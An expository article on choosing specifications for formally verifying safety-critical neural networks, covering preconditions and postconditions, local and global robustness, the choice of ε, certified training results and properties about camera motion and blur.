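# Choosing specifications for verifying safety-critical machine learning

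## What does it mean to verify a property of a neural network?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to check whether a system meets a specification, a precise description of its intended behaviour. It seeks a guarantee that covers every input to a trained network within a stated range. Testing cannot provide this guarantee because each test checks one input and leaves the rest of the range unchecked, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The demand for such guarantees comes mainly from avionics, self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and other uses where a rare mistake can be fatal. How useful a guarantee is depends on the specification, which consists of one or more properties that the network must satisfy.

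### Networks as functions

A trained network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), build this function up from layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple fixed function. Very often that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. There may be millions of weights, but computing f(x) takes only ordinary arithmetic, so claims about f are open to mathematical proof.

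A classifier is a network that assigns each input one of a fixed list of labels, usually by computing a score for each label and taking the highest. A policy maps the observed state of a system to an action, usually repeatedly. For any single decision, a policy that picks the highest-scoring of a few actions is a classifier. But a policy's actions affect the states it observes later. If it brakes, for example, the car's speed a second later will be different, whereas labeling a photograph doesn't change the photograph. Researchers therefore distinguish open-loop verification, which examines the network in isolation, from closed-loop verification, which examines it together with the system it controls. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes closed-loop verification as harder to scale. The basic vocabulary comes from the open-loop case.

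### Preconditions, postconditions and counterexamples

Most properties that current tools accept have one form:

for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

P is the precondition, which limits the inputs, and Q is the postcondition, which limits the outputs. Both are usually sets of linear inequalities. A verifier is a program that tries to decide whether the statement is true. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes this as a search for a counterexample, an input x that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, written P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x)). Finding such an x disproves the property, and proving that none exists establishes it.

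A toy braking policy is small enough to verify by hand. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1, the gap g to the car ahead and the closing speed s, and computes two scores:

brake = ReLU(2s − g)

no-brake = ReLU(g − s)

The rule "if g ≤ 0.2 and s ≥ 0.5, brake scores higher" holds for all of the infinitely many inputs it covers. Under this precondition, 2s − g is at least 1 − 0.2, so the brake score is at least 0.8. The difference g − s is at most 0.2 − 0.5, which is negative, so the no-brake score is 0.

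If we widen the condition on speed to s ≥ 0.1, the rule becomes false. At g = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the brake score is ReLU(0.2 − 0.2) = 0 and the no-brake score is ReLU(0.2 − 0.1) = 0.1, so the policy does not brake. Changing the precondition changed the verdict, even though the network stayed the same.

If s is positive and at least g, the no-brake score is 0 and braking scores higher. If s is below g, braking scores higher only when 2s − g > g − s, which simplifies to s > 2g/3. For gaps up to 0.2, the rule therefore holds with any lower limit on speed above 2/15, or about 0.133. At a speed of exactly 2/15 and a gap of 0.2, the two scores tie.

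### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. A sound but incomplete tool can return "unknown", which is a nuisance but less serious than reporting a false property as proved.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly contest whose entrants illustrate the difference. The developers of PyRAT describe their tool as sound in general and complete for ReLU networks. SobolBox samples inputs, refines the most extreme results, and reports that no counterexample exists if it finds none; its own description calls that answer "high-confidence but unsound". The contest's scoring shows that the field worries more about wrong answers than inconclusive ones. A correct answer earns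 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150.

The two possible verdicts also differ in how easily others can check them. The organisers confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and Cordeiro and colleagues discuss verifiers that produce a proof certificate for a separate, simpler program to check.

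Most modern verifiers combine bound propagation with branch-and-bound, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). Bound propagation starts with an interval for each input and computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer, up to the outputs. These intervals always contain every value the network can produce, but they may be too wide, because the method loses track of how values depend on one another. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], with y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The sum y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, so it stays within [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic treats y₁ and y₂ as independent and gives [−4, 4], which is too wide to prove that the sum never exceeds 3. Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each one separately. For x₂ in [0, 1], y₁ is at most 2 and y₂ at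 most 1; for x₂ in [−1, 0], the two limits swap. Both halves give an upper bound of 3 on the sum, which proves the property. Practical tools use tighter linear bounds than these intervals, and they often split on a neuron instead of an input, treating the case where a ReLU passes its value on separately from the case where it outputs zero. The search ends when every part is proved or one part yields a counterexample.

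Bollig shows that for ReLU networks any property written in linear real arithmetic (linear inequalities joined by "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers) is decidable, so an algorithm can in principle always determine whether it holds. For the most popular kinds of network and property, however, the problem is NP-complete, and complete verifiers fall back on splitting, a search whose worst-case time grows exponentially. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification becomes difficult in practice for networks of more than a few million neurons. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) observed in a workshop report, *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, that developers were restricting properties to very small fragments of the input range in order to get an answer at all. A proof therefore doesn't show whether its precondition is narrow because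 the hazard is narrow or because the verifier ran out of time on anything wider.

### Kinds of property

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties in use into three kinds. Geometric properties depend only on where the data points lie. The main example is local robustness, which means that a model's output stays the same, or nearly so, for all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. The second kind, which they call hyper-properties, must hold for any input, including those far from the data. Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs mean and usually take the form of permitted intervals. In their example, from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the network must not advise that the way is clear if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

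The braking rule is domain-specific because formulating it requires knowing what a gap and a closing speed are. A geometric property of the same policy might require its choice to stay the same when g and s each change by up to 0.05 from a recorded case at g = 0.1, s = 0.6. A property covering the whole input range could require that a higher closing speed at the same gap never lowers the brake score. This property also holds, because 2s − g rises with s and ReLU never decreases as its input rises.

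*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, sorts properties more finely, under eleven overlapping headings. Some closely match the three kinds that Cordeiro and colleagues later described. Robustness is a geometric property, and "input-output relations" are the precondition-and-postcondition rules that most domain-specific properties become. Others don't clearly fit any of the three kinds, including fairness across a population, assumptions about the distribution of inputs, coverage targets for testing, rules about behaviour over time, and properties of the training algorithm. The survey covers what a person might want to state about a learned system, whereas the three kinds stay close to what verifiers already take as input. Comparing the two lists gives a first measure of the specification gap, the difference between the properties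 that engineers can state and prove and the behaviour that users need.

The two works also use the word "hyperproperty" differently. For Seshia and colleagues, as in formal methods generally, a hyperproperty is one whose violation can be shown only with two or more runs of a system. Monotonicity is an example, since only a pair of decisions can show that a loan model favours the lower of two incomes, all else being equal. A limit on a network's output is not a hyperproperty in this standard sense, even if it covers every possible input, because a single bad output violates it. Robustness over all inputs is a hyperproperty because a checker must compare pairs of inputs. Robustness around one fixed input is not, because the expected label is already known and a single other input can show a failure.

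The first version of VNN-LIB, the field's common format for writing properties, assumed one network with one input and one output, so users who wanted to compare two inputs had to merge two copies of the network into one larger model. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that merging stops the verifier from sharing bounds between the copies, and that the merged file is no longer the deployed model. Their new version lets a property refer to several networks, or to several applications of the same one. Seshia and colleagues had judged that comparisons of two runs are, in theory, not much harder to verify than ordinary safety properties, so at least part of the difficulty came from the format.

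The most useful of these distinctions for choosing a specification is probably where a property comes from. A program can generate geometric properties from a dataset with no knowledge of the task, but domain-specific properties require a person who understands the hazard.

### Why specifications are partial

The braking rules above are partial specifications, which Devanbu and colleagues define as necessary conditions for a system to be correct. Breaking any of these rules makes a network faulty, but a network may follow them all and still drive badly.

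Engineers settle for partial specifications for much the same reason that they turn to machine learning, which is that they cannot precisely describe everything the system should do. A full specification fixes the right output for every input. This is easy for some functions. Bollig presents a ReLU network with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two numbers, and "the output equals the larger input" specifies it completely. But a line of ordinary code can compute the same function, so nobody needs to learn it from data. For a pedestrian detector, Devanbu and colleagues list what a full specification would have to cover, including distance, viewing angle, partial concealment, and the natural variety of human shapes and poses. Anyone who could write all that down precisely would nearly have written the detector, and Bollig makes the same point about recognising a dog in a picture.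 Industrial practice fits this argument. Devanbu and colleagues report that teams often have no formal requirements for a learned system, only a general goal and a score it must reach.

The argument holds only if stating the right answer is about as hard as computing it, which is not always the case. One set of networks in the 2025 competition predicts solutions to an optimisation problem in power grids. Four properties require the predicted flows, voltages and generator outputs to stay within the grid's limits, up to a tolerance. A person can write these properties without knowing how to solve the problem, though they don't establish whether a permissible solution is the best one. Another set of networks replaces a database index, and its specification lists input intervals with the output interval required for each. This is fairly close to a full specification, because the right answers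 for a database index are known.

For tasks that mimic human perception, by contrast, Seshia and colleagues consider a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible", although the larger system around the network may have a precise specification. Their example is an emergency braking system that must keep a minimum distance from obstacles whenever the car is moving. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) say the field concentrates on local robustness because it remains well defined for images and text, where rules about what the network should do are often impractical to write.

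Many engineering tasks fall between the power grid and pedestrian examples, with a few sensible rules but no complete specification. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Some of the properties to be verified limit how much disturbances in the readings can change the estimate. Others require the estimate to move in a consistent direction as readings shift, or to fall within an expected range when the readings lie in given ranges. A network could satisfy all of these properties and still give a wrong estimate for an ordinary bearing, because a wrong estimate can fall within the expected range.

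### Whether the specification is right

A verifier checks a model against a specification, but it has no information about whether the specification expresses what people need. When the widened braking rule failed at g = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the counterexample was genuine, but it did not show whether the policy or the rule was at fault. The policy may brake too late, or the rule may be too strict because a car closing that slowly does not need to brake. To decide, we need to know about stopping distances and road conditions, and the network contains neither.

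Some faults in a specification are still easy to find mechanically. *Containment Verification* (2026), which concerns proofs about ordinary software, describes two: a specification may be vacuous, meaning true of any implementation, or non-discriminating, meaning true even of a deliberately unsafe one. Its remedy is to rerun the proof on sabotaged versions of the software and confirm that the proof fails. The same idea applies to the toy policy. A rule with the precondition "g ≤ 0.2 and g ≥ 0.5" is vacuous, since no input meets it and every network passes. The original braking rule is not vacuous, but a policy that always brakes also satisfies it, and that policy would be dangerous on a motorway. Adding "if g ≥ 0.8 and s ≤ 0.2, no-brake scores higher" excludes that policy. The toy policy passes the new rule, with a no-brake score of at least 0.6 against a brake score of 0.

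An engineer can also introduce errors when translating a rule into a tool's language. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the engineer has to negate the rule by hand. The negation of "brake scores higher" is "no-brake scores at least as high". Suppose the engineer writes "no-brake scores higher" instead, with the precondition g ≤ 0.2 and s ≥ 2/15. The verifier will correctly find no such input and report success, even though the scores tie at g = 0.2 and s = 2/15, which violates the intended rule. Such mistakes are hard to spot in a long file, and Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in which one line of mathematics about a classifier with 792 inputs becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

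A specification can also be stronger than anyone intended. One example is the requirement that a small change to any input never change a classifier's label. Devanbu and colleagues show that no useful classifier can meet this requirement. A series of small changes can turn any input into any other, so if none of them changed the label, every input would have the same label. Engineers therefore usually check robustness only around a small sample of chosen inputs.

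## What does a proof of local robustness tell the user of a classifier?

A classifier F is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

for all x′, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x′) = F(x).

The precondition requires x′ to be within distance ε of x. The postcondition requires the label F(x) to score higher than every other label. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write it this way for a verifier in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. A proof shows that no disturbance up to size ε, accidental or deliberate, can change the classifier's answer at x.

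A proof that the classifier's answer stays the same near x does not show that the answer is correct, and researchers differ in whether they also check correctness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, compare the network's answer at each x′ with its answer at x, so a network that classifies a 3 as an 8 passes if it does so at every x′. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compare the network's answer at each x′ with the true label. They report certified accuracy, the share of test images on which the network is correct and a verifier can prove that it stays correct throughout the radius.

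The symbol ‖·‖ stands for a distance, and *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) lists the usual ones. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, ℓ₂ is the straight-line distance, ℓ₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and ℓ₀ is the count of numbers that changed. These distances can rank disturbances differently. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), brightening all 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and an ℓ₂ distance of 2.8, whereas turning one black pixel white gives 1 for both. Verification work mostly uses ℓ∞ because it gives each pixel its own interval, and bound propagation starts from these intervals.

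### Choosing ε

Boetius and Leue (2023) note in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that the local robustness formula treats the label at x as the known answer for the whole region. The formula therefore assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere within ε of x, and no verifier can test this assumption.

The assumption is false when ε is large enough. A uniform mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every possible image, so at ε = 0.5 a classifier that is robust at both a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8 would have to label the grey image as both a 3 and an 8, which is impossible. In general, no classifier can be robust at two examples with different labels once ε reaches half the distance between them, because the midpoint is then within ε of both.

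Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate the limits of a local robustness proof with a classifier that takes a single number as input. They trained it on five examples, with label 0 at 0, 0.3 and 0.4 and label 1 at 0.7 and 1. The closest examples with different labels are 0.4 and 0.7, so no classifier can be robust at all five with ε of 0.15 or more. The trained classifier switches labels at about 0.6946. It is robust at all five examples with ε = 0.005, but with ε = 0.1 it fails only at 0.7. Whether that failure is a fault depends on the correct label for inputs such as 0.65, which the training data do not determine.

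When ε is very small, it is safe to assume that every image within ε of the original has the same correct label, but the proof is nearly useless. Le and Cao trained ten networks to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. On average, the verifier certified 77% of the test images at ε = 0.0003 and 39% at ε = 0.0009. A greyscale image usually has 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so no other image in that format lies within 0.0009 of the original. On this scale, the proofs cover only changes too small for the format to record.

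Results can also change abruptly with ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Le and Cao's average fell from 82% at ε = 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar drop for shear, which slants an image sideways. The verifier certified 76 of 100 images at a strength of 0.1 and 4 at 0.2. A user can therefore learn little from the percentage of certified images without knowing ε and having a measurement of the disturbance it represents.

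### Why the property became standard

Specifying local robustness requires no knowledge of the task, so once somebody has chosen a distance measure and a value of ε, a program can turn any image dataset into thousands of properties. The property also addresses a real defect, since Szegedy and others found that imperceptible changes to an image could alter the label that an accurate network gave it. Cordeiro and colleagues trace the interest in local robustness to that paper, and add that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone because the property concerns inputs that are not in any dataset.

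Local robustness also gives people who build verifiers a large supply of uniform problems. Ren and colleagues used 500 problems built from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, to show that their search method cut average verification time by 17% to 30%. Neither dataset involves a safety-critical task. This is a reasonable way to compare tools and helps explain why local robustness is so commonly verified, but it is a weaker reason for a user to want the property.

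### How much the proofs cover

The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 lets each pixel vary over an interval at most 0.2 wide, so the box around one image fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or roughly 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of the space of possible images. Even if none overlap, 60,000 such boxes fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the space.

These figures make local robustness look worse than it is, because volume is an unfair measure. As Cordeiro and colleagues note, the inputs that a network meets in operation usually make up only a small part of the input space. Nearly all of the rest looks like television static, which no user needs a guarantee about. The fraction of the space that a box fills is also tiny for almost any radius. Even a box of half-width 0.45, in which a white stroke can fade to 0.55 while the black background rises to 0.45, would fill at most 0.9⁷⁸⁴ of the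 space, or about 10⁻³⁶.

More importantly, the next real input will usually fall outside all of the boxes. If we shift a handwritten 7 sideways by one pixel, some pixels at the edge of the stroke go from black to nearly white, which puts the image far outside a box of half-width 0.1. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, add that robustness around known inputs does not imply robustness around others, and that verifying a very large number of neighbourhoods takes too long to be practical.

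A user could treat the certified images as a sample and assume that the success rate carries over to new ones. Le and Cao tested how well this works. They trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made in training. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images the verifier could certify at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points around a mean of 54.3%. Le and Cao then split their 100 test images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.311 on the Mars images. Part of that weakness may be chance, since each half had only 50 images and the Mars networks differed less from one another. At the least, accuracy was no guide to the certified share,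 and users need proofs about the exact network they deploy.

The other response is to certify each input as it arrives. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) describes a test that needs little enough computation for this. It relies on a Lipschitz bound K, which means that moving the input by a distance d moves the list of scores by at most Kd. Under ℓ₂, a disturbance of size ε then changes the gap between any two scores by at most √2·Kε. If the top score leads every other score by more than that, the label cannot change. With K = 2 and ε = 0.1, the lead must exceed about 0.28. The bound can be very loose, so developers train the network to keep K small.

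Users can trust such a test only as far as they can trust the program that runs it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier implementations could wrongly certify outputs, in ways an attacker could exploit. Some relied on approximate algorithms that do not guarantee a sound result. If the estimate of K is slightly too low, the test passes inputs that should fail. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and verified the code itself.

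### Global robustness

A more ambitious property drops the fixed input and covers every pair:

for all x and x′, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x′) = F(x).

No classifier that uses more than one label can be locally robust at every point in a continuous range of inputs. Devanbu and colleagues explain that small steps can lead from any input to any other, so if no small step changed the label, every input would have the same label. Izza and Marques-Silva prove the same result and give an example classifier that takes a single number as input. It is not robust at 0.6946, however small the allowed change ε is.

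The proof that their classifier is robust at 0.7 with ε = 0.005 is correct about 0.7, so they go too far when they argue that any classifier declared locally robust is certain not to be, and that competition results declaring networks robust are necessarily incorrect. The mistake would be to treat a collection of such proofs as showing that the classifier is robust everywhere. Their theorem also assumes that every point in the space is a possible input. A classifier could be robust on all real inputs if they fell into well-separated clusters, one for each label, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen observe that a formal description of the meaningful inputs generally doesn't exist.

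Researchers have repaired the definition in several ways. Boetius and Leue formalise two of them: limiting how much the scores may change within ε, and adding an extra label that the network gives to inputs where it is not robust. Izza and Marques-Silva object to a limit on scores because a small change in score can still flip the label. The repair that verifiers have pursued furthest lately is to exempt inputs on which the network has low confidence. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, measure confidence by softmax, a function that turns the scores into positive numbers adding up to 1, and take the largest. Their property is

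for all x and x′, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ ⇒ F(x′) = F(x),

where κ is a chosen threshold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the lead of the top score over the next one instead, and search for the smallest lead that makes the property true.

For example, the one-number classifier computes 0.932x − 0.647 and answers 1 if the result is at least 0. Changing x by up to 0.1 changes the result by at most 0.0932, so it cannot change the label if the result is more than 0.0932 away from zero. This property holds for every real number x, but its condition excludes inputs between about 0.595 and 0.795, including the training example at 0.7.

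Because the precondition depends on the network's own output, the property can become vacuous unintentionally. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) reports a search for the lowest confidence threshold at which networks trained on census data were globally robust. For the larger disturbances, no valid input reached the threshold that the search returned, so the property held vacuously.

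### What verifiers have proved globally

Boetius and Leue showed how to express global properties for existing verifiers but ran no experiments. Athavale and colleagues verified networks of up to 50 neurons on four datasets of personal records. For a network that rates credit risk, they found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. The other three networks, which predict income, reoffending and success in law exams, were robust at every confidence above 0.5, and each proof took 50 seconds or less.

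That last result is weaker than it sounds for any network with only two labels. At the boundary between the labels, each has a confidence of exactly 0.5, and right beside the boundary one has slightly more. If no input with a confidence above 0.5 can change its label, then changing the numerical inputs can never cross a boundary. The network must then give the same answer for every input, or change its answer only when a category changes. A network that always gives the same answer could match the accuracies of these three networks, 0.74 to 0.94, if one label is common enough.

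Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen worked with images and larger networks, of 20 to 2,077 neurons, and allowed three hours per problem. For the largest network, trained on MNIST, the threshold for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel was 25% of the highest confidence any input could produce. The most confident real digits reached 42%, so the guarantee covers some of them. For shifts of one to three pixels, the threshold was 99%, far above the confidence of any digit in the dataset. Across all their experiments, the proven threshold averaged 0.9 times the highest confidence found in the dataset. Although a global guarantee of this kind covers infinitely many inputs, it often covers very few of the ones a user will see.

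Network size also remains a limit. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which presents a faster method, reports that earlier verifiers of confidence-based robustness handled at most tens of neurons, while local tools handle thousands. This description fits verifiers that use the softmax definition of confidence introduced by Athavale and colleagues. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had already verified larger networks by defining confidence as a difference between scores, which avoids approximating softmax.

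### The cost in accuracy, and errors under disturbance

Ordinary networks are hard to certify at useful radii, so researchers train networks to be easier to certify. Certified training penalises a network for an upper bound on its worst error within ε of the original image, instead of its error on the image itself. Mao and colleagues compared the main methods under equal conditions. The figures below are for MTL-IBP, one of the most effective methods. TinyImageNet is a harder collection of photographs.

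| Images and ε | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

Certified networks lose much more accuracy on photographs than on digits, where the loss is slight. At ε = 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the certified network mislabels nearly half of the undisturbed CIFAR-10 images, compared with 9% for an ordinary network.

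Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately disturbed images without aiming for proofs, reduces accuracy less. At 2/255 it gave 88.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the network withstood strong attacks on 72.4% of the images, compared with 67.7% for the network in the table. Yet the verifier certified none of the first ten images for the adversarially trained network within its limit of 1,000 seconds each. A failure to certify is therefore poor evidence that a network is fragile.

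A user who accepts a loss of accuracy presumably expects fewer errors in the field, but the evidence for that is mixed. Mao and colleagues applied 15 kinds of artificial corruption to MNIST images. Certified training generally helped networks keep their accuracy, but it failed on changes in brightness, and networks with higher certified accuracy did not reliably do better under corruption. The comparison also favors certified networks, because it measures the fraction of its original accuracy that each network keeps rather than how many errors it makes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a certified network that lost no accuracy under corruption would still make more errors than an ordinary one that kept only 60% of its accuracy.

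Stability might still help as a warning sign if wrong answers tend to be less stable than right ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested this on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, measuring stability with sampled disturbances instead of proofs. It scored each warning sign by the probability that a random error looks more suspicious than a random correct answer, so guessing gets 0.5. Stability scored 0.737, while the network's highest softmax probability, which needs no extra runs, scored 0.815. Stability beat another simple measure, the margin between the top labels, by 0.05 to 0.11 on images with added noise, but did worse than the margin on blurred ones.

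All of these corruptions were artificial. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) cites several earlier studies for the claim that robustness to synthetic disturbances does not necessarily carry over evenly to natural ones. So far, certified accuracy seems to be a weak predictor of errors in deployment.

### When the property fits the hazard

Local robustness is most useful against a disturbance with a known bound. Suppose a sensor's maker guarantees that every reading is within ε of the true value. The true input is then within ε of the received one, so a proof of robustness within ε of the received input shows that sensor error did not change the classifier's answer. The proof needs no other assumption about the noise. However, many kinds of noise have no hard limit, only a range they rarely leave, and the guarantee does not apply when they leave it.

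Malicious tampering is the other strong case for proving local robustness. An attacker who can alter each pixel by at most ε cannot change the label of a certified input, whatever attack they use. In *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) call resistance to small changes a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, and argue that certification ends the cycle in which each new attack defeats the last defence. They also suggest that the conflict between accuracy and certification may not be fundamental, although it was still large on CIFAR-10 for the methods that Mao and colleagues compared.

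The minimal-requirement argument is strongest when a network fails verification. If a verifier finds a counterexample that people cannot tell apart from the original image, the network has a fault, even if it performs well otherwise. A proof of robustness tells the user less, because few hazards consist of small independent changes to each pixel. A different camera angle or a change in the light can change most pixels by far more than ε. A sticker on a road sign completely changes a small patch of the image, and an attacker who can reach the sign but not the camera's data has no reason to stay within ε.

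## How can a property refer to what an image shows?

A driver might state a rule as "if there is a stop sign ahead, stop". The postcondition is easy to write because it concerns one label or one command, but the precondition is hard because a verifier needs it as inequalities over pixels. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out that such a formula would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign.

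The usual form of precondition, a list of linear inequalities, makes this worse, because if two images satisfy the list, so does every blend of the two. For example, if one photograph with a stop sign on the left and another with a stop sign on the right both satisfy the list, their average also satisfies it, even though it shows two half-transparent signs. Joining many lists with "or" avoids this in principle, but somebody would still have to write them all.

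To compare the ways around the problem, suppose that a classifier reads images from a car's front camera and gives each one a traffic-sign label or "no sign". Its requirements might include:

- **Recognition:** when the car is 50 metres from a stop sign, the label is "stop".
- **Camera position:** the label stays the same if the camera turns or shifts slightly.
- **Light and blur:** the label stays the same in dimmer light or a slightly blurred image.
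- **False alarms:** the label is not "stop" when there is no stop sign.
- **Serious errors:** a stop sign never gets a label that tells the car to carry on, such as "priority road".

Safety guidance contains similar requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of a car that must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) recommends specifying the operating conditions, such as a degraded camera, for each performance requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, requires the system to reject images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake unnecessarily.

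### Physical changes with few parameters

A single number can describe how far a camera has turned, which makes the camera requirement one of the easiest to express. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, verify properties such as

for all κ in [0°, 5°], F(x_κ) = F(x₀),

where x₀ is a recorded image, κ is the angle by which the camera turns, and x_κ is the image it would then have taken. The classifier still reads pixels, so they first have to work out how each pixel depends on κ.

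When a camera views a flat object from two positions, a formula called a homography matches each pixel of the new image to the point it shows in the old one. If a camera with a focal length of f pixels turns sideways by κ, the central pixel shows a point f·tan κ pixels from the old centre. With f = 50 and κ = 5°, that is about 4.4 pixels, enough to turn many pixels at the edge of a sign from dark to light. The point usually falls between pixels, so its brightness is calculated as a weighted average of the neighbouring ones. The brightness of each new pixel is then a function of κ alone.

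Verifiers work best with straight lines, so Durand and colleagues enclose each curve between linear bounds. They fit a line to samples of the curve, then shift it far enough that the curve cannot cross it between samples. For example, if a lower bound is too high by 0.01 at 0° and by 0.03 at 1°, and this error can change by at most 0.1 per degree, then the error between the two samples is at most (0.01 + 0.03)/2 + 0.1/2 = 0.07. Lowering the line by 0.07 makes it a valid bound. More samples allow a smaller shift.

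This method requires no extra training, but it assumes that the object is flat, that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves, and that the lens distortion is known. A stop sign fits these assumptions much better than a pedestrian. The object need not be flat if the camera only turns about its own centre.

Durand and colleagues tested networks from the verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets, including the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of road-sign photographs. The table gives the share of images for which the verifier proved that a correct label would not change.

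| Camera rotation, up to 5° | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

The verifier also certified none of the traffic signs for shifts of up to a metre along any axis. Some of these failures may not be faults in the networks, because the verifier ran out of time on 178 of the 600 GTSRB problems and the bounds admit some images that no camera position would produce. But earlier work had found these networks fragile under small pixel changes, and the result stayed the same when Durand and colleagues filled the empty borders of the rotated images with reflected scenery instead of black.

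They also examined a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. The verifier certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. An aircraft on approach routinely turns by more than that. The developers had not trained this network for robustness, so the figures don't show what a better network could achieve.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a camera benchmark, MetaRoom, in which networks of four and six layers assign one of 20 labels to indoor images of 32 × 56 pixels. A dense three-dimensional scan supplies the view from each camera position, so the scene need not be flat. The competition's organisers give the verifier only each pixel's lowest and highest values over the range of positions. This precondition therefore admits images in which neighbouring pixels look as they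 would from opposite ends of the range. A proof is still valid, but it is harder to find than with bounds that tie every pixel to the same κ.

Blur is simpler. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) describes blurring and sharpening with one strength s between 0 and 1. If a pixel has brightness 1 in the sharp image and 0.4 in the fully blurred one, a linear blend gives it brightness 1 − 0.6s. Brightness changes in a straight line as s increases, so there is no curve to enclose. The property covers a chain of networks that compress an image, reconstruct it after transmission and classify it. The final label must match the label of the clean image. A uniform change in brightness also needs only one parameter. A shadow across half a sign, or low sun behind it, needs more parameters and a formula for how they change each pixel.

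Varying several parameters at once is harder. Durand and colleagues vary one at a time in their benchmark results. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) varies all six coordinates of a camera's position and orientation for a robot's policy, but it samples positions, and its guarantee holds with a stated probability rather than for every position in the range.

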